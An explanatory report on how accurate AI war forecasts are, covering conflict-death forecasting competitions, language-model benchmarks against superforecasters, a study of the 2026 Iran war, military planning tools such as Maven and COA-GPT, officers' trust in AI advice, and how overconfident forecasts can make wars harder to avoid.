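Outsiders can now check the accuracy of two kinds of AI war forecasts. Statistical systems trained on records of past violence estimate how many people will be killed in each country. Language models use news reports to estimate the probability of almost any event, such as a ceasefire lasting until June.

### Forecasting deaths

VIEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), though PRIO rarely learns how they use them. Canada's defence department and armed forces also run a contest to forecast conflict deaths.

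In 2023 VIEWS invited other researchers to compete, and 13 teams entered 24 models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, which was to use data up to April 2024 to forecast the deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could forecast for every country, or for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East.

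Each forecast had to give probabilities for different death tolls, because a single expected number can hide the risk of a massacre. A 1% chance of 100 deaths, for example, has the same average as one certain death.

The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible death toll *x*, it takes the forecast probability *F*(*x*) that the toll would be *x* or lower. It compares this with *o*(*x*), which is 1 if the actual toll was *x* or lower and 0 if it was higher. It then squares the gaps and adds them up:

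Score = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *o*(*x*))² d*x*

Lower scores are better. If 100 people die, a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 100 deaths scores 100 × 0.5² = 25, and one who was certain of no deaths scores 100.

Hegre and colleagues tested four simple rules on earlier years, using data up to the previous October. These are the scores for countries:

| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–23 |
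|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| No change from the latest month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Same range as the country's past 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Same range as all countries over 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

In 2019, forecasts based on a country's recent past had 60% less error than predicting no deaths. In 2022, they had slightly more error than predicting no deaths. Most of the largest errors came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. The "no change" rule failed in 2023 because it used the deaths of October 2022, a terrible month in Ethiopia's civil war, as the forecast for every month. A peace agreement stopped most of that fighting in November 2022.

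The competing teams used more elaborate methods. One extracted topics from a large collection of newspaper articles, and others used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Yet in February 2025, partway through the test year, PRIO ranked a simple benchmark based on the past year's deaths above every entrant, for both countries and squares. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict the change in deaths, a constant forecast of no change beat most of the models.

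The models are least accurate when violence breaks out somewhere peaceful. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one of the stronger entrants, which was better at predicting where people would die than when. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any deaths. The model put the chance of violence in one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, at less than 1%, but a significant number of people died there. It also predicted deaths in quiet squares close to active fighting.

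PRIO found a similar pattern when it checked civil war forecasts that its researchers had made about a decade earlier. Counting a probability of at least 50% as a prediction of war, the forecasts predicted 30% of the wars between 2010 and 2018. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised that share to nearly 70%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 0.6% to 3.5%. The forecasts were good at identifying which countries would have wars but not when the wars would start, and they missed Libya and Syria in 2011. They still did much better than Fearon and Laitin's model, which predicted two out of 33 new civil wars, although PRIO's count seems to include wars that were already under way.

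*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) found that VIEWS and a neural network called HydraNet both clearly beat "no change" on most measures, although "no change" stayed competitive on the Brier score. HydraNet used only the pattern of past violence, with no political or economic data, and beat VIEWS on the main measure. That measure scores how well a system ranks dangerous places above safe ones, which is easier than forecasting the number of deaths.

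Forecasting further ahead is even harder. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tested its model on six-month periods because it is probably impossible to reliably predict how violence will develop over 12 months.

None of these systems predicts who will win. A forecast of 2,000 deaths a month in Ukraine would fit a Russian breakthrough, a Ukrainian one or a stalemate. It could help an aid agency decide where to send food, but it would be little help to a commander deciding whether to attack.

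### How a language model makes a forecast

A commander can ask a language model directly whether an attack will succeed, but developers usually add software that finds information for the model and combines several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent information and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

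To forecast whether a besieged town will fall by the end of the month, such a system might look up how close the attackers are, whether supplies are getting in and how long similar sieges lasted.

Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers who had entered bots in a tournament in autumn 2025. It concluded that when everyone uses leading models, choices about the surrounding software make a much larger difference than the choice of model. The language model an AI adviser uses is therefore a poor guide to how well the adviser forecasts.

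### Remembering the answer

Past wars are a poor test of language models because the models' training data may include the outcomes. A model asked to forecast American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War can give a low number because that data included the result, though its reasoning may look like foresight. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before the forecast. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research finding that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably solve the problem.

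Leakage can also happen with events that came after the model's training, because a web search may return a page written or updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, discusses a system that got a Brier score of 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had scored 0.111 on the same questions. The system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of its search results.

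Even that small amount could matter, because the lead was also very small. A system exactly as good as the superforecasters would also have scored 0.108 if it had looked up the answers to 3% of the questions.

### Live tournaments

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by using only questions about events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, a research group, some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases, including one of armed conflicts.

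Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about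 unusual events.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters last made their predictions in 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it planned a new round with them for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

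Good Judgment raised a second objection in the spring, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026): people were declaring that AI had reached parity with superforecasters based on a leaderboard that left out market questions. Superforecasters led the nearest AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's July result largely resolves this objection.

The blogger Scott Alexander was a little more cautious, estimating in July that the very best humans were still slightly ahead and that AI would match them in about six months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). But some top forecasters told him they were no longer confident of beating AI.

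On market questions, forecasters also see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have done better than nearly all of them.

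### The first week of the Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 let researchers test language models on a war that was not in their training data. Li and colleagues chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March, such as the first strikes, Iran's retaliation and Qatar's halt to gas production. They wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, each tied to one of these points, and five broader questions that they asked at all 11.

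The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. For each question, a model received articles that 12 news outlets had published before the event. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and when they no longer fitted in a model's input, the researchers dropped the oldest. Each model answered each question once, with a probability. The researchers compared the answers with what had happened by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later.

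They scored the answers by subtracting the mean absolute error from one:

Score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |*p* − *o*|

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the result, as in the Brier score, but a higher score is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Theme | Example of a question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
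| Spread of the war | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | Will gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Leadership and political signals | Will Iran seek ceasefire talks? | 0.67 |
| **All questions** | | **0.72** |

The average forecast was 28 percentage points away from the result. The models were better at tracing the economic effects of an attack than at predicting what governments would do next.

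Unlike the Brier score, this score rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance scores an average of 0.58 by saying 70%, but 0.70 by saying 100%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score, 0.63, against 0.75 for Gemini and Qwen, but this may be partly because it gave more cautious probabilities. The study also has no simple benchmark, such as always predicting escalation, which might have scored well too because many of the questions asked whether the war would continue or get worse.

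Some forecasts were impressive. At the first point, before the attack, the models' estimates of the chance of American strikes on Iran averaged 81%. Several models' answers included the argument that the United States had sent so many forces to the region that it could not withdraw them without losing credibility.

But the models were not always consistent. GPT-5.4 gave the strikes a 75% chance but, when asked separately, gave a 60% chance that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Gemini's answers were 75% and 65%. These answers are hard to reconcile, even though the two outcomes are not exact opposites, since a government can prefer talks and still end up bombing. The officials in Friedman's survey made a similar mistake when they tended to believe whichever version of a statement they saw.

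The models did worst at predicting whether Iran would abandon its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons. On average, they gave this an 82% chance, but it had not happened by the time the researchers checked.

Li and colleagues also asked repeatedly how and when the war would end. Before the attack, every model expected a fairly quick and clean resolution. Their estimates grew longer as the war spread:

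| Model | 27–28 February | 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fighting eases in 1–4 weeks | Fighting eases in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini | Decided in 2–4 weeks | Intense fighting for 4–8 weeks, hostilities end in 3–6 months |
| Qwen and Kimi | Fighting eases in 2–6 weeks | Fighting eases in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

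The later estimates look quite good so far. The ceasefire of 8 April came just under five weeks after 6 March, within the 4–8 weeks that three of the models gave for the intense fighting. Gemini's estimate for the end of hostilities was too short, since the two sides were still exchanging strikes in December. Nobody can score these estimates properly, because the researchers summarised them from longer answers and they have no probabilities.

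The study's protection against leakage may also have failed in places. One question, set just after the first strikes on 28 February, asked whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer mentioned that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study dates to 3 March. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, the highest of the five models, but it seems to have had reports that Iran had already retaliated. News sites often update an article without changing its date, which could explain how later news got in. The other four models wrote as if the strikes had not happened yet, so the problem may not have affected every answer.

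All 42 questions also concern one week of one war. If Iran had surrendered on the third day, many of the answers would have changed together. The results are therefore closer to a single test than to 42 independent tests, and Li and colleagues present their work as a case study rather than a benchmark.

### From news questions to war plans

A model that predicts next month's news well may still be bad at judging whether a plan will win a war. Feedback on war forecasts is much slower, because a war can last for years, while ForecastBench can start ranking a system within weeks. Developers can correct a system's probabilities after thousands of short-term questions, but they will never have thousands of wars on which to check that the correction still works.

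Tournament questions are also mostly about what will happen, while a commander needs to know what would happen if he chose one plan over another. No prediction market offers a price for a secret plan, so the adviser would not have a market estimate to draw on, like those that most ForecastBench entrants failed to improve on. And victory depends heavily on how leaders respond to losses and threats, the kind of question on which the models in the Iran study were weakest.

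Secret information is less clearly an obstacle. An adviser that reads only public news won't know where the enemy's reserves are, but armed forces can give it their own intelligence. Such information may also matter less than officials assume. Martin (2026) notes in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that the Good Judgment Project, a team of mostly amateur forecasters, was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified material. The project's questions closed as many as 549 days after the forecasts, so good forecasting isn't limited to the near future.

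Martin also tested ways of combining 694,442 of the project's forecasts. The most accurate method took an average that gave more weight to people with good records and frequent updates, then moved the result further from 50%, for example from 70% to about 78%. It beat several machine-learning models. The adjustment helps because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. It would make a single overconfident official's forecast worse.

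The strongest reason for optimism is that language models are improving quickly and can answer far more questions than any human staff. An AI adviser could break a plan into predictions that people can check within days, such as whether a bridge will still be standing on Friday or whether a brigade will receive its fuel on time. It would quickly build a track record on those questions, even if wars remain rare.

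Combining the parts would still be difficult. If a plan needs five steps to succeed and each has an independent 85% chance, the whole plan has only a 44% chance:

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

In a real operation the steps affect one another. A destroyed bridge can delay the fuel, and an enemy who sees the first step succeed may move reserves to stop the second. The adviser could therefore be well calibrated on every step and still misjudge the whole plan's chance of success.

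## What do military AI advisers do today, and how far do officers trust them?

Armed forces already use AI advisers widely, but mostly to find and choose targets. Most of the tools that try to estimate whether a plan will succeed are still experimental.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six things these systems do. They take in many kinds of data, tailor information to each user, let users build their own displays, automate some steps that follow a decision, share one picture of the situation, and connect directly to other systems. The list does not include estimating whether a plan will win. The closest example is a tool that alerts a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour, assesses the risks and suggests responses.

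### What is in use

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines intelligence from many sources, identifies possible targets and ranks them. An Army corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

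*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps expanded its access in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The number of users doesn't show how much they trust Maven, since the Pentagon's leaders have also pushed units to adopt it.

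The table sorts the main systems by what they do and how far they have got.

| Task | In use | Experiments and trials | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data and reports | Maven (United States); Delta, GisArta and Kropyva (Ukraine) | | |
| Proposing targets | Maven; Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | | |
| Drafting plans | | Thunderforge, COA-GPT and IFPV | Tools to schedule air missions and ammunition deliveries |
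| Comparing courses of action | Tools for US Air Force studies | Thunderforge; the US Air Force's DASH experiments | |
| Estimating how a plan will turn out | Combat models, mostly without AI | RAID, COA-GPT and IFPV | War games in which AI plays every unit |

China is experimenting with AI advisers for tactical and strategic decisions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. There is less evidence about NATO as an organisation. American researchers presented COA-GPT at a NATO symposium in 2024, but that doesn't show that the alliance uses it.

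Israel's systems have drawn the most criticism. Early reports said officers had only seconds to review each person the Lavender system proposed as a target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that those reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

The evidence on planning tools is thinner. Thunderforge is a planning project at the American military's Pacific and European commands. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims a time saving in its title. Even if the figure is right, it measures speed, not the quality of the plans. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress by August, according to Kane and Chaudhry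 (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

Some tools are only proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe one that would keep artillery supplied with ammunition and another that would shorten the 72 hours it takes to plan a day's air missions. They think collecting the data would be harder than building the software, because individual units keep much of the data in their own spreadsheets and slides. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for software that drafts plans, and criticises most earlier research for not systematically analysing the steps a military staff follows.

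### AI in the Iran war

The United States relied heavily on Maven when it attacked Iran in February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters in charge, used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day.

AI also helped protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who said AI had cut the time for a threat warning to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This benefit doesn't depend on predicting how the war will end.

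None of these accounts describes AI forecasting the war's outcome. In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former American official Steven Feldstein says that the targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. They don't assess whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory.

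Later events support him. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", but Iran was still fighting.

The article's title overstates its evidence, because the former officials it cites say the software largely did what its designers intended. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with help from AI. That may be right, but we can't tell from one war whether AI made the result better or worse, because nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it.

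Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Maven's results "magic on the battlefield", but also said the department had underestimated how long earlier wars would last. He now wants to use its data to work out what supplies a war of 90, 120 or 180 days would need. This is a promising use because supply needs are easier to calculate than who will win, although someone still has to estimate how likely each length is.

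### How a planning tool estimates an outcome

A tool that compares plans has to predict, at least roughly, what each one would achieve. It can simulate each plan or use a language model to assess it. COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, does some of both.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system that drafts military plans. A staff officer enters the objective, the terrain and the position of every unit on both sides. The system gives this information, along with short extracts from military doctrine, to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, which writes one or more plans within seconds. The officer can ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the officer approves a plan, the system plays it several times in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and reports a score and the losses on both sides.

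In the test, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score was:

Score = 10 × (units that cross a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units that retreat across a bridge − friendly units lost)

Suppose all 16 units cross. The plan scores 170 if they destroy all 17 enemy units but are wiped out themselves (160 + 170 − 160), and also if they destroy one enemy unit and lose none of their own (160 + 10). Few commanders would consider those results equal. The formula also gives no separate points for taking the objective.

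COA-GPT scored better on average than earlier AI systems. After two rounds of human advice, its best version scored within 3.4% of an expert who controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard. But it lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI systems, probably because each unit followed one order for the whole battle. The advice was the same every time and told the system which enemy units to attack and which bridge to leave to the scouts, so part of the improvement came from a person who already knew a good plan.

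The simulation has several of the same problems as older combat models. The enemy did not adapt. Its units moved to fixed positions, except for one air unit that patrolled a set route. The researchers represented American tanks with adjusted versions of the game's "Siege Tanks", so the result depends on the range, damage and health they chose, much as older models depended on firepower scores. They tested each version of COA-GPT in 50 simulated battles, ten for each of five plans. Because the game has little randomness, the 50 battles are closer to five independent results, and all of them share the same assumptions about the enemy.

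Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that the simulated enemy is simplistic and want future simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions of his own. They were testing whether a language model could write usable plans quickly, and it could, but the test is much weaker evidence that the score can forecast a real battle.

COA-GPT's other assessment comes from the language model alone. Before the simulation starts, the model writes an explanation of each plan. Its instructions require it to explain why the plan can work and why the benefits justify the risks. They don't call for it to say when a plan will probably fail, so an officer who reads only the explanation gets an argument for the plan.

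Officers could instead ask a language model for a percentage chance of victory. The answer might draw on far more history than a game does, but it could also reflect the views of historians who already knew who had won when they judged which generals were good leaders.

Newer projects combine the two methods, so errors in one can pass to the other. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a language model for war games. About 17.5% of its initial training text came from the results of computer-assisted war games, including the simulations JCATS and OneSAF. It then learned from 45,000 expert decisions about how simulated events should turn out. If a simulation gives surprise too little weight, the language model can learn the same mistake, and users will have no equation to check for it. Stockfisch found an earlier form of this problem in 1975, when organisations used one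 model's untested results as data for another.

*IFPV* (2026) has a language model write plans and then tests them in a simulation with an active opponent. That should catch some plans that work only if the enemy does not react, but the test is only as realistic as the simulated opponent. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that systems that try to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old mistakes of attrition-based thinking.

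### Choosing from thousands of plans

AI can also add error by comparing many plans. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, AI systems offered thousands of solutions to battle-management problems, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). If a computer scores that many options and recommends the best, it will tend to pick one whose score is too high. A human staff comparing three plans would hardly notice this error.

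Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its estimates are typically wrong by ten percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 82% on average. The commander will see a plan that appears to have an excellent chance but is no better than the other 999. With only three plans, the highest estimate would average about 58%. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimiser's curse. A staff can reduce it by re-estimating the chosen plan's chances with a separate method.

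### RAID: predicting the enemy's next move

In 2005, long before language models, the American military's research agency, DARPA, ran two experiments that tested a computer adviser called RAID against human staff. RAID predicted what enemy fighters in a city would do over the next 30 minutes and recommended countermoves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the experiments.

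Each commander fought the same simulated battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. Five human players controlled the enemy and did not know whether RAID or the staff was advising the commander. The commander had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, against 20 enemy teams of three.

The side with RAID scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs of battles. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if RAID and the staff were equally good, there would still be about a 24% chance that RAID would score higher in at least 11 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID's average score was 75.5 and the staff's was 72.3. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, below the usual standard of 95%.

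RAID predicted where the enemy would go more accurately than the staff did. On average, the staff's predictions were about twice as far from the enemy's actual position as RAID's. RAID also detected four of the enemy's nine feints, one more than the staff.

The conditions helped the software. Both sides knew exactly where everyone was, and RAID received perfectly accurate data in a form it could read. DARPA planned to remove this advantage in later experiments. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores don't show whether they would have trusted it if free to ignore it.

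RAID's predictions were at least easy to check against what the enemy did, but it did not predict who would win a war.

### Trusting too much and too little

Trusting a machine's advice too much or too little can kill people. The first error, relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, is called automation bias. The second, rejecting the advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, is called algorithm aversion.

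On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that American forces were involved and that the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that officers should always be sceptical of the machine would not have helped them.

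### The cadet experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

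In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told the cadets whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Cadets | Public |
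|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer, according to its summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper doesn't explain why it gives two sets of switching rates, but in both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public. The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice, and give shares of all those rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

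Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public reacted about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, meaning it depended more on what they knew about the adviser's testing. They suggest that military education may be the reason, but the experiment can't show this.

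The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often than the public partly because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to insist on their answers. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

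The figures for rejecting correct advice may be much too high. The paper counts 516 rounds for the cadets, which is almost exactly how many easier rounds should have included AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Counting those rounds as rejections would make algorithm aversion look far more common than it was. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may keep their answers because they are confident, not because they distrust the AI.

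The researchers also decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the adviser described as "well-tested" was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to give more weight to a tested system. This means a false or exaggerated claim about testing could lead careful officers to trust a bad adviser.

The cadets also came from a single course, fewer than half of those invited volunteered, and they had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

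### From identifying aircraft to predicting wars

The experiment suggests that trained people can learn when to trust a machine on a task with quick, clear answers. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft, practised with feedback and could often see for themselves when the advice was wrong. A commander who receives an 85% estimate for a campaign has no such guide and may wait years for the result.

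Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general in charge of battle-management programmes, prefers narrow uses of AI for a similar reason. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can then still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An experienced officer may know that a suggested route crosses a swamp, but nobody has seen enough similar wars to have that kind of intuition about how the next one will turn out.

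A commander planning a campaign has more than ten seconds to decide. The extra time could reduce automation bias if the staff uses it to look for separate evidence, such as the results of similar operations. Reading the adviser's own explanation will help less. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models encourage too much deference by writing fluently and giving precise coordinates and rankings.

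An adviser's success at easier tasks could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven correctly locate hundreds of vehicles has good reason to trust it to locate the next one, but not to predict who will win.

Officers may find it hard to trust locations and outcome forecasts to different degrees when both appear on the same screen. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems. If the Pentagon adds outcome estimates to it, a barely tested forecast could look as official as a well-tested location.

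Officers who have learned where one model tends to be wrong may also have to start again when they switch to another. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight.

The US Air Force wants its people to become more comfortable with AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. This will require new doctrine, training and permissions, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*. But greater comfort is useful only where the agents are trustworthy. In Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, the Air Force's head of studies, Eliahu Niewood, acknowledges that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into war games. He hopes that AI versions of commanders and operators will help. They might, by making choices the game's designers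 did not expect, but somebody would first have to check that they behave like real commanders under pressure.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on protecting civilians, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. Analysts can often begin that check within hours of an air strike. To check a forecast about a war, they need a record of exactly what the adviser predicted, kept until the war ends.

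## How can overconfidence about winning start or widen a war?

An overconfident forecast can do harm long before anyone can check it, because a government that expects to win may reject a peace deal it would otherwise accept. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out when this happens. He started by asking why wars happen at all, since war harms both sides and both would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting.

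### Why a deal usually exists

Suppose countries A and B claim the same territory. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. On average, fighting is worth 50% − 10% = 40% of the territory to A, so A should prefer any deal that gives it more than 40%. The same is true of B. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 therefore leaves both countries better off than a war.

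More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and the war costs the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, both prefer a deal to war when A's share is between:

*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ

The distance between these limits is the combined cost of the war, 20% in the example. Fearon calls it the bargaining range.

Bueno de Mesquita argued that leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them. Fearon replied that this doesn't explain why a war happens, because both sides may expect to gain from fighting but expect to gain more from a deal.

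The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling on war and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thinks the second assumption is usually reasonable, because governments can add money or other concessions to a deal. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year.

### How optimism removes the deal

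Now suppose each government has an adviser who overstates its chance of winning. Each side's true chance is still 50%, and each would still lose 10% from the fighting itself.

| Each adviser overstates the chance by | Estimated chance of winning | Smallest share each side accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| 5 points | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 10 points | 60% | 50% | Only an even split |
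| 15 points | 65% | 55% | None |

In the last row, the two governments together demand at least 110% of the territory. A deal becomes impossible when their estimates add up to more than 100% by more than the combined cost of the war:

0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, which is more than 0.20

Underestimating the cost of war has the same effect as overestimating the chance of winning. Suppose each side's adviser puts that side's chance of winning at 55% and its cost at 4% of what is in dispute. Each side then demands at least 51%, so no deal exists, even though neither error looks large. An adviser who is right about who will win can still help cause a war by underestimating casualties.

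Ordinary habits of judgement could remove much of the room for a deal. When Friedman put opposite versions of the same question to different officials, for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. If two governments each asked their own staff "How likely are we to win?" and the average answers also added up to 110%, half of the bargaining range in the example would disappear. Few of Friedman's questions resembled that one, so the actual total could be higher or lower.

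One side's optimism may not prevent a deal. If only A overestimates its chance of winning by 15 points, A demands at least 55% of the territory and B accepts anything above 40%, which leaves five points of room for a deal. But A gets more than half of the territory because B believes A is ready to fight. This gives every government a reason to look more confident than it is.

Fearon argues that fully rational governments with the same information would agree on each side's chance of winning. If such governments disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are. They can't settle the disagreement just by talking, because each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. He accepts that real governments may also disagree because of emotion, or because war is too complicated for analysts to reach the same conclusion from the same facts. AI advisers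 could make this last kind of disagreement more likely if two governments use different models.

### Are people who expect to win more likely to attack?

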